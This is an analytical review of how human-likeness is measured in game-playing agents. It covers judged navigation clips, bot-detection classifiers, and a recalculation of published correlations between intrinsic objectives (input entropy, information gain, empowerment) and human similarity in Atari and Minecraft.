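Before showing judges the clips, Devlin and colleagues hid the players' names and removed the opening jump onto the main map. They also cut the last one to three seconds of the human recordings, because people had to stop the recording by hand and stood still while they did so. The cut was sensible, because judges could otherwise have recognised every human by the pause at the end, and this accident of recording could easily have decided the result.

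The length of a recording can also affect how well people judge it. Milani and colleagues left out recordings shorter than ten seconds because judges in a trial run couldn't assess them. Since a trained agent needed about 12 seconds to reach its target, this probably removed some of the fastest runs. After editing, the remaining clips averaged 15.3 seconds for the hybrid agent and 8.3 seconds for the symbolic one, and the researchers suspect this difference made judges less certain about the symbolic agent.

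Clips this short can't show whether a player keeps repeating a mistake, which was one of the clearest signs of a bot in *Unreal Tournament*. The players in the navigation tests also couldn't jump, fight or use special abilities. Passing shows that an agent can run like a person for a few seconds, but people might still recognize it as a bot within minutes in a real match.

Judges who play alongside the agent could block its path or see how it reacts to them. But Milani and colleagues point out that in earlier studies of this kind, some players concentrated on winning and others on finding the bots, which made their judgments unreliable.

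### Training a classifier to judge

Human judges are slow and expensive. The BASALT organisers spent $14,849 on their 3,049 comparisons, or nearly $5 each. A researcher who wanted to check an agent at every stage of its training would need thousands more comparisons.

Devlin and colleagues therefore tried to train classifiers, programs that sort recordings into categories, to take over the judging. They had 140 recordings from seven players. They trained the classifiers on 100 recordings from four of the players and 198 recordings of agents, and kept the 40 from the other three players for testing. They labeled each training recording by whether a person or an agent had produced it, not by what judges thought of it, because they assumed that human verdicts would be too costly to collect in large numbers.

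They compared six classifier designs. Two received the character's position and two received the video. In each pair, one used single moments and the other used short sequences. The fifth received a map of the whole route. The sixth received a "bar code", made by squeezing each video frame into a single line and placing the lines side by side.

The researchers then compared the classifiers with the 60 human judges in two ways. Accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which the classifier picked the same clip as the majority of judges. Rank correlation tests whether the classifier favoured its choice most strongly in the pairs where the judges agreed most with one another. It is 1 if the two orders match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The results are averages over five training runs:

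| Classifier's input | Human and agent: accuracy | Human and agent: rank correlation | Two agents: accuracy | Two agents: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, single moments | 0.850 | 0.364 | 0.475 | −0.244 |
| Position, sequences | 0.850 | 0.173 | 0.400 | −0.249 |
| Video, single frames | 0.633 | −0.041 | 0.225 | −0.165 |
| Video, sequences | 0.767 | 0.220 | 0.425 | −0.056 |
| Map of the route | 0.583 | 0.222 | 0.525 | −0.093 |
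| Bar code | 0.717 | −0.009 | 0.475 | −0.095 |

The best classifiers separated humans from agents well. But when both clips showed agents, no classifier did noticeably better than guessing, and all of the rank correlations were negative. A developer therefore couldn't use these classifiers to tell whether a new agent looked more human than the last one.

This failure is unsurprising given the training method. Both agents had the same label, "agent", so the classifier was not trained to recognize which one looked more human. A perfect classifier would give both the lowest possible score.

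The high accuracy on the other pairs is also less informative than it seems. In each of the 12 pairs that included a human, most judges correctly identified the human, so a classifier could agree with them just by identifying the human too. Only the eight pairs with two agents could show whether a classifier had learned what people consider human-like. With so few pairs, a classifier that agreed with the judges three quarters of the time would match them on four or fewer about once in nine tests. The result for any single design is therefore weak evidence, though it would be surprising if one of the six were much better than it appeared.

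The two best classifier designs used the character's position, which judges never received as numbers. The agents could turn only by certain fixed angles, while the human players steered with a mouse, so these classifiers may have detected the fixed angles. Judges may have noticed the agents' turns as jerky movement, or they may have relied on something else.

More accurate classifiers wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which is about imitating people's written messages, not gameplay, used a language model as a judge. In most conditions, the model was at least as accurate as human judges at telling real messages from generated ones. But when such a judge is right and people are wrong, its verdict is a poor guide to what people perceive, so a substitute for human judges would also have to make their mistakes.

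### Differences that nobody notices

Some researchers only want to know whether a player is a person or a bot. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a network to tell the two apart in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a game in which two players take turns moving small squads of soldiers. The network receives up to 250 successive states of a match. Each state consists of six maps, which show features such as obstacles and the soldiers' health, and 20 running totals, such as the damage each side has done.

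They report an F1 score of 0.92. For humans, this score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of people the network recognised, FP the number of bots it mistook for people, and FN the number of people it mistook for bots. The published figure is the average of the scores for humans and bots. When the network decided that a player was human, it was right 87 percent of the time, and it recognised 81 percent of the humans. These figures give an F1 of 0.84 for humans, so the score for bots must have been close to 1.

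Bots were easier to classify because nearly all of the data came from them. Of the 93,195 matches, 89,667 were between two bots, and people made up about 2.6 percent of the players. A program that always answered "bot" would have been right about 97 percent of the time, so the score for humans is a better measure of how well the network works. All the bots used the same planning method, so the network may have learned patterns specific to that method and might miss a different kind of bot.

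The network still scored 0.88 with the running totals alone, but only 0.59 with the maps alone. Most of the useful information seems to be in quantities such as the share of damage done with grenades or to a player's own side. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a bot that won a match by shooting through its own soldier to hit the last enemy, which people rarely do and a spectator would notice. Few spectators would notice that a player's grenades did slightly more damage than usual over a whole match, though the study used no human judges to test this.

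Suppose a classifier can always recognise an agent but no person can. If human-likeness means how human the play looks to people, this agent is fully human-like, even though it doesn't behave as humans do. Whether that matters depends on what the agent is for. The designer of a computer-controlled character only needs to convince the players. A company that bans bots, or a scientist who uses the agent as a model of human behaviour, also has to consider differences that people can't see.

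Classifiers can also serve as a target for training. Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest improving the bots until they fool the classifier, then retraining the classifier and repeating the process. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their own classifiers as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed classifier and get high scores for play that no person would consider human.

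A classifier's high accuracy shows that an agent plays consistently differently from people, but not that the difference is large. A classifier could easily recognise an agent that released every button a sixtieth of a second too early, while a person would find it almost impossible. Lin and colleagues found that Go players have recognisable habits too, so being recognisable doesn't put an agent's play outside the human range. It would be fairer to train the same kind of classifier to pick out one person from all the others, then check whether the agent is any easier to pick out.

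## How intrinsic objectives correlate with human similarity

Matusch and colleagues studied whether task reward or an intrinsic objective correlates more strongly with similarity to human play. Their method takes less compute than training a separate agent on each signal and comparing the results.

### Calculating objectives from recorded play

The study recorded everything its agents saw and did in 26 pairings of agent and game, which came to 2.1 billion frames and about nine terabytes of data. It reduced each recording to a table of transition counts N_ijk and used the table to calculate one value per objective for each pairing. It then checked whether agents that scored higher on an objective also scored higher on human similarity.

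An intrinsic objective can be measured even for an agent that was not trained to pursue it. For example, PPO was not trained to see many different screens, but the number it saw can be counted from a recording of its play.

Training an agent on a new objective would take another long run in every game. Matusch and colleagues compared eight versions of information gain, which alone would have taken 32 training runs across the four games. Because they used stored recordings, each version needed only a new calculation. The method also avoids an ambiguity in training experiments, where an agent may play badly because its objective is poor or because the learning algorithm failed to maximise it.

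A correlation can't show what would happen if an agent maximised the objective, because something else may raise both the objective and human similarity. In Seaquest, for example, an agent that survives longer will probably see more screens in total and more of the screens that people saw, whatever its goal is.

Training on an objective can also destroy the correlation that made it look promising. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. As long as the cars drive in a typical human way, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximise average speed made total commuting time longer than it was under ordinary driving.

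Intrinsic objectives can fail in a similar way. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with an imaginary machine that has two modes. The agent must choose one at the start and can't switch later. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether an alarm will ever ring, and then the display switches off. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits and colours in response to button presses. They follow a random rule that the agent already knows, so it learns nothing from them. Yet the policies that maximise certain rewards for rare screens, for surprise or for influence over the display all choose play. If none of the agents in a set of recordings ever found such a display, researchers could not tell from the recordings that an agent trained on one of these rewards would stay in front of it.

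### Input entropy

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts intrinsic objectives into three families, based on the variety of states visited, prediction and learning, and the agent's control over outcomes. The three objectives in the 2020 study fit these families well, but the boundaries are loose. Matusch and colleagues treat the prediction errors that ICM and RND maximise as forms of input entropy, while the 2026 paper groups prediction error with information gain.

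A tiny invented game is enough to calculate all three. It has two screens, A and B, and two buttons. An agent has played it for 12 steps, with these counts:

| Current screen | Button | Next screen is A | Next screen is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 4 | 0 |
| A | Right | 0 | 4 |
| B | Left | 2 | 0 |
| B | Right | 2 | 0 |

On screen A, the button determines what comes next. On screen B, both buttons lead back to A.

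Input entropy measures how widely and evenly the agent's experience is spread over different screens:

C = −Σ_i A_i ln A_i

A_i is again the share of the agent's frames in bucket *i*. This agent spent 8 of its 12 steps on screen A and 4 on screen B, so its input entropy is −(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3), or about 0.64. Equal time on both screens would give the maximum of ln 2, about 0.69.

An agent that maximises input entropy during training usually needs a learned model to estimate how rare each screen is. Once the recording is complete, it is enough to count how often each bucket of similar screens appears. But this count gives every new bucket equal value. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy because its random camera movements kept producing images that looked different.

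### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an agent has learned from experience about what follows each screen and action. To calculate it, Matusch and colleagues imagine an observer that starts knowing nothing about the game and updates its beliefs after watching the agent's transitions.

The observer holds a separate belief for each combination of screen and action. In the example, the belief about pressing left on screen A concerns one unknown number, the probability that screen A comes next. At first, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After seeing screen A follow, the observer finds high values more plausible than low ones. With more than two screens, the belief covers a list of probabilities, one for each possible next screen. A Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each list is.

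The entropy of the belief shows how spread out it still is. Information gain is the total amount by which this entropy has fallen:

I = Σ_ij ( H[Dir(1)] − H[Dir(1 + u_ij)] )

Dir(1) is the initial belief. The list u_ij has one entry for each possible next screen, which is 1 if that screen has ever followed screen *i* and action *j*, and 0 if it hasn't. The entropy of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_1 to α_K is

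H[Dir(α)] = ln B(α) + (α_0 − K) ψ(α_0) − Σ_k (α_k − 1) ψ(α_k)

where K is the number of screens, α_0 is the sum of the parameters, and B and ψ are the beta and digamma functions, which standard mathematical software can calculate.

With two screens, the initial belief has an entropy of 0. After one kind of transition, the entropy falls to −0.193 (unlike the entropy of a list of counts, the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative). Each of the four rows in the table contains one kind of transition, so each contributes 0.193 and the total information gain is 0.77. The agent pressed left four times on screen A and only twice on screen B, but this doesn't affect the total because u_ij records whether a transition happened, not how often.

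Real games have so many possible screens that each distinct transition adds about 0.42 to information gain, whether or not the same screen and action have led to a different screen before. Information gain is therefore roughly 0.42 times the number of distinct transitions. An agent that sees many different screens usually makes many different transitions, which helps explain why input entropy and information gain turned out to be nearly interchangeable.

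Matusch and colleagues ignored repetitions because the games are close to deterministic. In their recordings, over 80 percent of the combinations of screen and action led to only one next screen, and they argue that seeing such a transition once is enough to learn it. That percentage may exaggerate how predictable the games are, because a combination that occurs only once can have only one recorded result.

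### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how strongly an agent's actions determine what it sees next. The 2020 version looks one step ahead and calculates the mutual information between the action and the next screen. In other words, it asks how much easier it becomes to guess the action after seeing its result:

E = H[a | x] − H[a | x, x′] = Σ_ijk P_ijk ln( P(j | i, k) / P(j | i) )

P_ijk is the share of all transitions that went from screen *i* to screen *k* by action *j*. P(j | i) is the share of visits to screen *i* on which the agent chose action *j*. P(j | i, k) is the same share, counting only visits that led to screen *k*.

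On screen A, the agent pressed each button half the time, so an observer could only guess which one came next. The following screen shows which button the agent pressed, so the value for screen A is ln 2, or 0.69. On screen B, the next screen is always A whichever button the agent presses, so the value is 0. The agent spent two thirds of its time on screen A, so its empowerment is 2/3 × 0.69, or 0.46.

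The formula printed in the paper divides by sums over screens where it should use sums over actions. As printed, it could never give a result above zero, but the published values for all the learning agents are positive, so this is probably a typing error that didn't affect the program.

Most definitions of empowerment don't depend on what the agent chooses. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual one, which takes the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve in a given state:

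E(s) = max over p(a | s) of I(A; S′ | S = s)

By this definition, screen A is worth 0.69 even to an agent that always presses left there. The 2020 version would give that agent 0 on screen A because it measures "realised" empowerment, which depends on the options an agent actually uses. It would also give a low value to an agent that always follows the best route, and to one that does nothing.

The empowerment estimate also depends on how often an agent returns to the same screen. A screen visited once adds nothing, because the recording contains only one action there. If an agent visits a screen twice and presses different buttons, and a passing fish makes the next screens differ, the calculation credits the whole difference to the buttons and the estimate comes out too high. In Minecraft, where screens rarely repeat, the random agent had the highest input entropy of all the agents but the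 lowest empowerment of any except the no-op agent. In Breakout, it had the highest empowerment. Matusch and colleagues say this is because almost every action in Breakout moves the paddle. The random agent also saw far less varied screens than the learning agents, so it must have returned to the same ones more often, which would make the effect of its actions easier to detect.

Looking only one step ahead leaves out delayed effects, such as a torpedo in Seaquest that reaches a shark several frames after the player fires it.

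### The published correlations

Matusch and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. These are the correlations with human similarity:

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft | All 26 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
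| Information gain | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Task reward | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The last column pools all the games. Its figures match the average of the four games' correlations, weighted by the number of agents, as they would if each game's values were first rescaled to have the same mean and spread. The pooled correlations therefore compare agents within a game and don't reflect differences between games. If the raw values had been pooled, an objective could have appeared to track human similarity merely by being higher in Breakout, where human similarity is about a thousand times as high as in Minecraft.

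Matusch and colleagues report that the pooled correlations are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They present the single-game correlations only as exploratory results, because each is based on seven agents, or five in Minecraft.

Input entropy correlates more strongly with human similarity than task reward does in three of the four games. Information gain and empowerment each do so in only two, and in Minecraft task reward has the highest correlation of any objective, at 0.96. The Minecraft result is weak evidence for task reward, however, because the four agents other than the no-op agent earned almost the same reward, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between them and the no-op agent.

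Seaquest strongly affects the pooled ranking. The random agent and the two agents trained only on curiosity earned little reward there, but their screens overlapped with the human players' screens about as much as the best scorers' did. This is why task reward's correlation with human similarity is only 0.37. Seaquest accounts for more than half of input entropy's overall lead over task reward, and without it information gain would have no lead.

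The three intrinsic objectives correlate less with task reward than with human similarity:

| Correlation with task reward | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft | All 26 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The correlations for Montezuma's Revenge are close to zero, even though curiosity is well known to help agents in this game. This is because the agents that scored highest on the intrinsic objectives did not earn the most points. RND without task reward had the highest input entropy and information gain but earned only about 0.2 points per step, while RND with task reward earned 4.2. ICM without task reward had the highest empowerment and earned nothing. Curiosity may still be needed to find the points, because PPO,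 which pursued only task reward, earned almost none.

Matusch and colleagues suggest that task reward "distracts" curious agents from seeking new screens. In Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, both curiosity agents had lower input entropy when they also received task reward. But in Breakout, ICM with task reward had the highest input entropy of all, perhaps because an agent that keeps the ball in play and removes blocks sees new arrangements of the wall.

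They also compared the intrinsic objectives with one another:

| | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft | All 26 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy and information gain | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Input entropy and empowerment | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Information gain and empowerment | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In every game, the agent with the highest input entropy also had the highest information gain. Matusch and colleagues conclude that maximising either would have similar effects, whereas empowerment seems to measure something different and might be worth combining with one of the others. Maximising input entropy wouldn't necessarily have the same effects as maximising information gain, because the two could stop being correlated once an agent tries to maximise one of them. Since their correlation is 0.95, their strong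 results also aren't two independent pieces of evidence for intrinsic objectives.

### What changes with other versions of the measures

Matusch and colleagues tried four ways of calculating information gain. They also tried two ways of sorting screens into buckets: with the same brightness boundaries for all agents, as in the main results, or with separate boundaries for each agent. The pooled correlations were:

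| Version of information gain | Task reward, shared boundaries | Human similarity, shared boundaries | Task reward, separate boundaries | Human similarity, separate boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique transitions (main version) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Raw transition counts | −0.44 | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Logarithm of counts | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Square root of counts | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

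The textbook version of information gain uses raw counts, so the observer updates its belief after every transition, including repeated ones. With shared boundaries, this version reverses the result, and agents with more information gain are less similar to humans.

The Dirichlet formula suggests a reason. When there are very many possible screens, seeing ten different transitions once each gives an information gain of about 4.2, while seeing the same transition ten times gives about 8.4. The initial belief is spread so thinly over the possible next screens that each repetition still changes it a lot. The raw-count version can therefore give a higher value to an agent that repeats itself than to one that explores, even though the objective is meant to reward exploration.

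This makes the negative correlation weak evidence against information gain in general, but it shows how much the result depends on the way information gain is calculated. Matusch and colleagues write that they found unique transitions "more effective" in practice, which suggests that they compared results before choosing that version. Logarithms and square roots both gave higher correlations with human similarity, so they did not choose the version that correlated best. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) later used the logarithm to study people and agents in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*.

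Changing the measure of human similarity matters too. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes account of the time spent on each screen, replaces the Jaccard index, the pooled correlations become:

| | Jaccard index | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Task reward loses most of its correlation, and input entropy's lead over it grows from 0.22 to 0.51. Empowerment, which was level with task reward, now correlates far more strongly. An agent that scores well may reach many of the screens that people reached but divide its time among them quite differently, for instance by repeating one high-scoring manoeuvre. The paper gives only pooled figures for this version, so it's unclear whether one game accounts for most of the drop.

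This is the study's best evidence for its main claim, because the comparison with task reward gives a stronger result on a measure that is less sensitive to rare accidents.

### The recommendation and its limits

Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task reward for designing general agents that behave like human players. In the abstract, they claim that input entropy and information gain correlate more strongly with human similarity than task reward does, and the pooled figures support this. In the closing discussion, they extend the claim to the third intrinsic objective, empowerment. This is wrong for the Jaccard index, where empowerment's correlation of 0.66 is slightly lower than task reward's 0.67.

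The paper also says that the intrinsic objectives correlate with human similarity consistently, while task reward does so strongly in only half of the games. This seems to apply two different standards. Elsewhere it counts a correlation of 0.56 between empowerment and human similarity in Montezuma's Revenge as strong. The correlation for task reward in the same game is 0.69, so by that standard task reward correlates strongly in three of the four games. Empowerment also reaches only 0.44 in Seaquest, as the paper acknowledges.

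The agents' own results seem to support adding curiosity to task reward at least as well as they support replacing task reward with curiosity. In Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the highest human similarity had trained on both. The difference in Seaquest is tiny (0.0037 against 0.0035 for the best agent without task reward), but in Montezuma's Revenge it is considerable (0.0120 against 0.0081).

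Matusch and colleagues acknowledge that they had little human data, that they didn't know what instructions the players had received, and that their way of shrinking images doesn't account for what the images show.

The unknown instructions probably don't weaken the conclusion much. Players in both datasets were encouraged to succeed at the task, which should, if anything, have increased the correlation between task reward and human similarity.

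The crude images affect both sides of the correlation, because the same buckets determine human similarity and all three intrinsic objectives. Matusch and colleagues expect the random agent in Minecraft would have lower information gain if similar views shared a bucket. But the neural network they propose for grouping screens would also change the human similarity values, so it is hard to predict whether the correlations would rise or fall.

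## Whether the published correlations hold up

Matusch and colleagues print the value of every objective for every pairing of agent and game, so anyone can recalculate their correlations. The figures below are new calculations from those values, not published results. In these calculations, input entropy's lead over task reward depends on a single agent, the one that does nothing.

### Reproducing a published value

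The Pearson correlation between input entropy C and human similarity S is

r = Σ (C − C̄)(S − S̄) / √( Σ (C − C̄)² × Σ (S − S̄)² )

where C̄ and S̄ are the averages over the agents. An agent adds a large amount to the top line if it is far from average on both quantities. In Montezuma's Revenge, the averages are 6.745 for input entropy and 68.43 for human similarity, which the table multiplies by 10,000 to make it easier to read:

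| Agent | Input entropy | Human similarity × 10,000 | C − C̄ | S − S̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 1.9008 | 1 | −4.844 | −67.43 | 326.61 |
| Random | 7.1812 | 69 | 0.437 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| ICM, curiosity only | 7.9123 | 63 | 1.168 | −5.43 | −6.34 |
| RND, curiosity only | 8.4405 | 81 | 1.696 | 12.57 | 21.32 |
| PPO | 7.1757 | 70 | 0.431 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| ICM with task reward | 7.1073 | 75 | 0.363 | 6.57 | 2.38 |
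| RND with task reward | 7.4942 | 120 | 0.750 | 51.57 | 38.66 |

The products add up to 383.56. The squared differences add up to 28.77 for input entropy and 7,439.71 for human similarity, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 462.66. Dividing 383.56 by 462.66 gives 0.83, the value Matusch and colleagues report. The same calculation reproduces to within 0.01 all twelve of their Atari correlations with human similarity.

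The no-op agent supplies 326.61 of the 383.56, or 85 percent. Its share is 74 percent in Breakout and 70 percent in Seaquest.

### Without the no-op agent

Leaving out the no-op agent in Montezuma's Revenge raises the averages to 7.552 and 79.67, and the other six agents look much less orderly:

| Agent | C − C̄ | S − S̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.371 | −10.67 | 3.95 |
| ICM, curiosity only | 0.360 | −16.67 | −6.01 |
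| RND, curiosity only | 0.889 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| PPO | −0.376 | −9.67 | 3.64 |
| ICM with task reward | −0.445 | −4.67 | 2.07 |
| RND with task reward | −0.058 | 40.33 | −2.33 |

The products now nearly cancel, summing to about 2.5. The squared differences add up to 1.399 and 2,135.33, and the square root of their product is about 54.7, so the correlation is 2.5 / 54.7, or about 0.05. Among the agents that do something, input entropy barely predicts human similarity in this game.

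These are the correlations with human similarity for all four objectives, with the no-op agent left out:

| | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.62 | 0.68 | −0.74 | 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.45 | 0.96 |
| Average of the three | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| Published average, with no-op | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

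Averaging is a fair way to pool the games because it reproduces the published totals. For input entropy, weighting each game by its number of agents gives (7 × 0.96 + 7 × 0.89 + 7 × 0.83 + 5 × 0.89) / 26, or 0.89.

Task reward's correlation with human similarity hardly changes, while those of input entropy and information gain lose much of their strength and end up slightly lower than task reward's. Empowerment's correlation becomes negative. In Seaquest, PPO has the highest empowerment of all the agents but the lowest human similarity of any except the no-op agent, which isn't apparent from the published correlation of 0.44.

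Matusch and colleagues also claim that all three intrinsic objectives correlate more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. This claim holds up better, except for empowerment. Without the no-op agent, the average correlation with task reward is 0.20 for input entropy and 0.12 for information gain, compared with 0.49 for each with human similarity. For empowerment, it is −0.04 with task reward and −0.29 with human similarity.

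The Minecraft data can't show whether the correlations hold up, because the paper prints its human similarity values to one significant figure. Without the no-op agent, three of the four remaining agents have a value of 0.00003, and the fourth has 0.00004. As printed, these values give correlations of −0.61 for input entropy and 0.82 for task reward. But 0.00003 could be rounded from anything between 0.000025 and 0.000035, and some values in that range would make the correlation for input entropy positive.

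### How much one more agent matters

Six agents per game are very few, and the new ranking is no more secure than the old one. Removing one more agent from all three Atari games gives these averages:

| Agent removed besides no-op | Input entropy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ICM, curiosity only | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| RND, curiosity only | 0.47 | 0.63 |
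| PPO | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| ICM with task reward | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| RND with task reward | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Input entropy has the higher correlation in three cases and task reward in the other three. If both agents that learn nothing are excluded, which is arguably the most natural choice for a study of trained agents, input entropy's correlation is slightly higher.

The 0.96 correlation between task reward and human similarity in Montezuma's Revenge depends heavily on one agent, RND with task reward, which earned four times as much as any other agent and had by far the highest human similarity. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.45, and the correlation for input entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.33. Task reward and human similarity may still be related, since the people in the recordings scored tens of thousands of points, and an agent that never scores can't reach the screens they saw after scoring.

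In Seaquest, human similarity still correlates more strongly with input entropy (0.62) than with task reward (0.07), which supports Matusch and colleagues, but that result depends on including PPO. PPO scored fairly well in the game but had less than half the human similarity of the other active agents. Without it, the correlations are 0.42 for input entropy and 0.48 for task reward. The evidence for input entropy is more consistent in Breakout, where removing the random agent, an outlier, leaves the correlation for input entropy at 0.82 and lowers the one for task reward to 0.33.

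A rank correlation reduces the influence of extreme values without removing any agents. It replaces each value with its place in the order, so the no-op agent simply comes last, however far behind it is. With all seven agents, the results are:

| Rank correlation with human similarity | Input entropy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Seaquest | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.43 | 0.95 |
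| Average | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Input entropy is ahead in two games, but the averages are nearly equal. The large published lead therefore reflects how far the no-op agent is from the others, not just the fact that it ranks last.

### Whether the no-op agent belongs in the comparison

The no-op agent affects the published correlations much as adding a newborn baby to a group of six adults would affect the correlation between height and vocabulary. The baby would make that correlation strong even if taller adults knew no more words than shorter ones. The correlation would be real but useless for predicting which adult has the larger vocabulary.

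Matusch and colleagues included the no-op agent because they wanted a wide range of behaviour. They describe it and the random agent as the low-entropy and high-entropy extremes. The no-op agent is a sensible test of whether a measure separates activity from inactivity, and both input entropy and human similarity pass it.

However, choosing agents for their extreme entropy also tends to raise the correlation between entropy and anything else that inactivity lowers. The paper's recommendation is about which objective to give an agent that should behave like a human player. That is a choice between agents that act, so the no-op agent is little help in making it.

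The paper reports only pooled correlations for the version of human similarity based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so this check can't be applied to it. That version gave input entropy its largest lead over task reward (0.77 against 0.26), and the no-op agent may have inflated that lead too. But the no-op agent probably didn't cause task reward's low correlation, since an agent that comes last on both task reward and human similarity would normally raise the correlation between them. Publishing the value for each agent would make these results much easier to assess.

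### Two numbers from the same buckets

Input entropy and human similarity would be somewhat correlated even if neither had anything to do with humanlike play, because both are calculated from the same list of buckets.

Suppose the human players filled 1,000 buckets, and 2 percent of the buckets that any agent fills are among them. An agent that fills 1,000 buckets shares 20 with the humans, so its human similarity is 20 / 1,980, or 0.010. An agent that fills 10,000 shares 200, so its human similarity is 200 / 10,800, or 0.019. If both agents divide their time equally among their buckets, their input entropies are 6.9 and 9.2. The second agent is higher on both measures only because it filled more buckets, since each agent shares the same 2 percent of its buckets with the humans.

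The effect reverses once an agent has reached most of the human screens. If an agent that has reached all 1,000 goes from 50,000 total buckets to 100,000, its entropy rises but its human similarity falls from 0.02 to 0.01. So using the same buckets for both measures can strengthen or weaken the correlation, depending on how many human screens the agent has yet to find. The no-op agent sees very little, so both of its values are low.

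Faults in the grouping, such as a flickering object that splits one situation into several buckets, also change human similarity and all three intrinsic objectives together. Task reward comes from the game, so it has no such built-in connection to human similarity, and its correlation can't be compared fairly with those of the intrinsic objectives.

One remedy is to calculate the intrinsic objectives from one grouping of screens and human similarity from another, such as the learned states Lin and colleagues use for playstyle distance. A correlation that remained would be much better evidence. Using separate brightness boundaries for each agent, as Matusch and colleagues did in one of their variants, doesn't solve the problem because both quantities still use the same 8 by 8 picture.

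### How much evidence 26 pairs provide

Matusch and colleagues calculate statistical significance from 26 pairings of agent and game. With 26 independent pairs, any correlation above about 0.39 would be significant at the 5 percent level. The four pooled correlations with human similarity, from 0.66 to 0.89, are well above that threshold, while empowerment's correlation of 0.41 with task reward is barely above it. But the pairs aren't independent, because the same agents are measured in several games, so the effective sample size is smaller than 26.

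An agent behaves differently in different games, so the 26 pairs contain more information than seven would, but it's hard to say how much more. Each game has only one set of human recordings, so any peculiarity in them affects every agent's human similarity in that game. The agents also resemble one another. ICM and RND, for example, both use PPO to learn from their rewards. The brightness boundaries in each game also depend on all the agents in it. The no-op agent's four pairs account for roughly three quarters of input entropy's pooled correlation.

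Each pair also comes from a single training run, and another run might change the order of the agents. Matusch and colleagues note that ICM earned slightly more reward than RND in Seaquest, while Taiga and colleagues found the opposite in 2019.

Within one game, six agents are too few for precise estimates. A correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Of the twelve single-game correlations calculated without the no-op agent, only those for task reward in Montezuma's Revenge and information gain in Breakout do. Input entropy's correlation in Montezuma's Revenge is 0.05, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.83, so the recalculation doesn't prove that input entropy and human similarity are unrelated in that game.

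The published test also falls short of supporting the recommendation because it checks whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether input entropy's correlation is higher than task reward's. Input entropy has the higher correlation in three of the four games in the published figures, but if the two objectives were equally likely to have the higher correlation in any game, input entropy would have it in at least three of four 31 percent of the time. Showing that one objective generally tracks human play better would require many more games, with several training runs in each.

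### The impossible values in Breakout

Three agents in Breakout have the same human similarity, 0.0346, which is above the maximum that each agent's entropy implies. The conflict is largest for ICM with task reward, which has at least 16.8 million buckets. If there were 250,000 human frames, that many buckets would limit its similarity to about 0.015.

One possible explanation is that Matusch and colleagues used more human frames than they state. The full dataset contains more for at least one of their games, since Kanervisto counted 335,276 frames for Montezuma's Revenge. But an index of 0.0346 in Breakout would require at least 580,000 human frames, each in its own bucket, and the agent would have to reach every bucket. Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate count for Breakout, but their average of about 397,000 frames per game would raise the limit only to 0.024.

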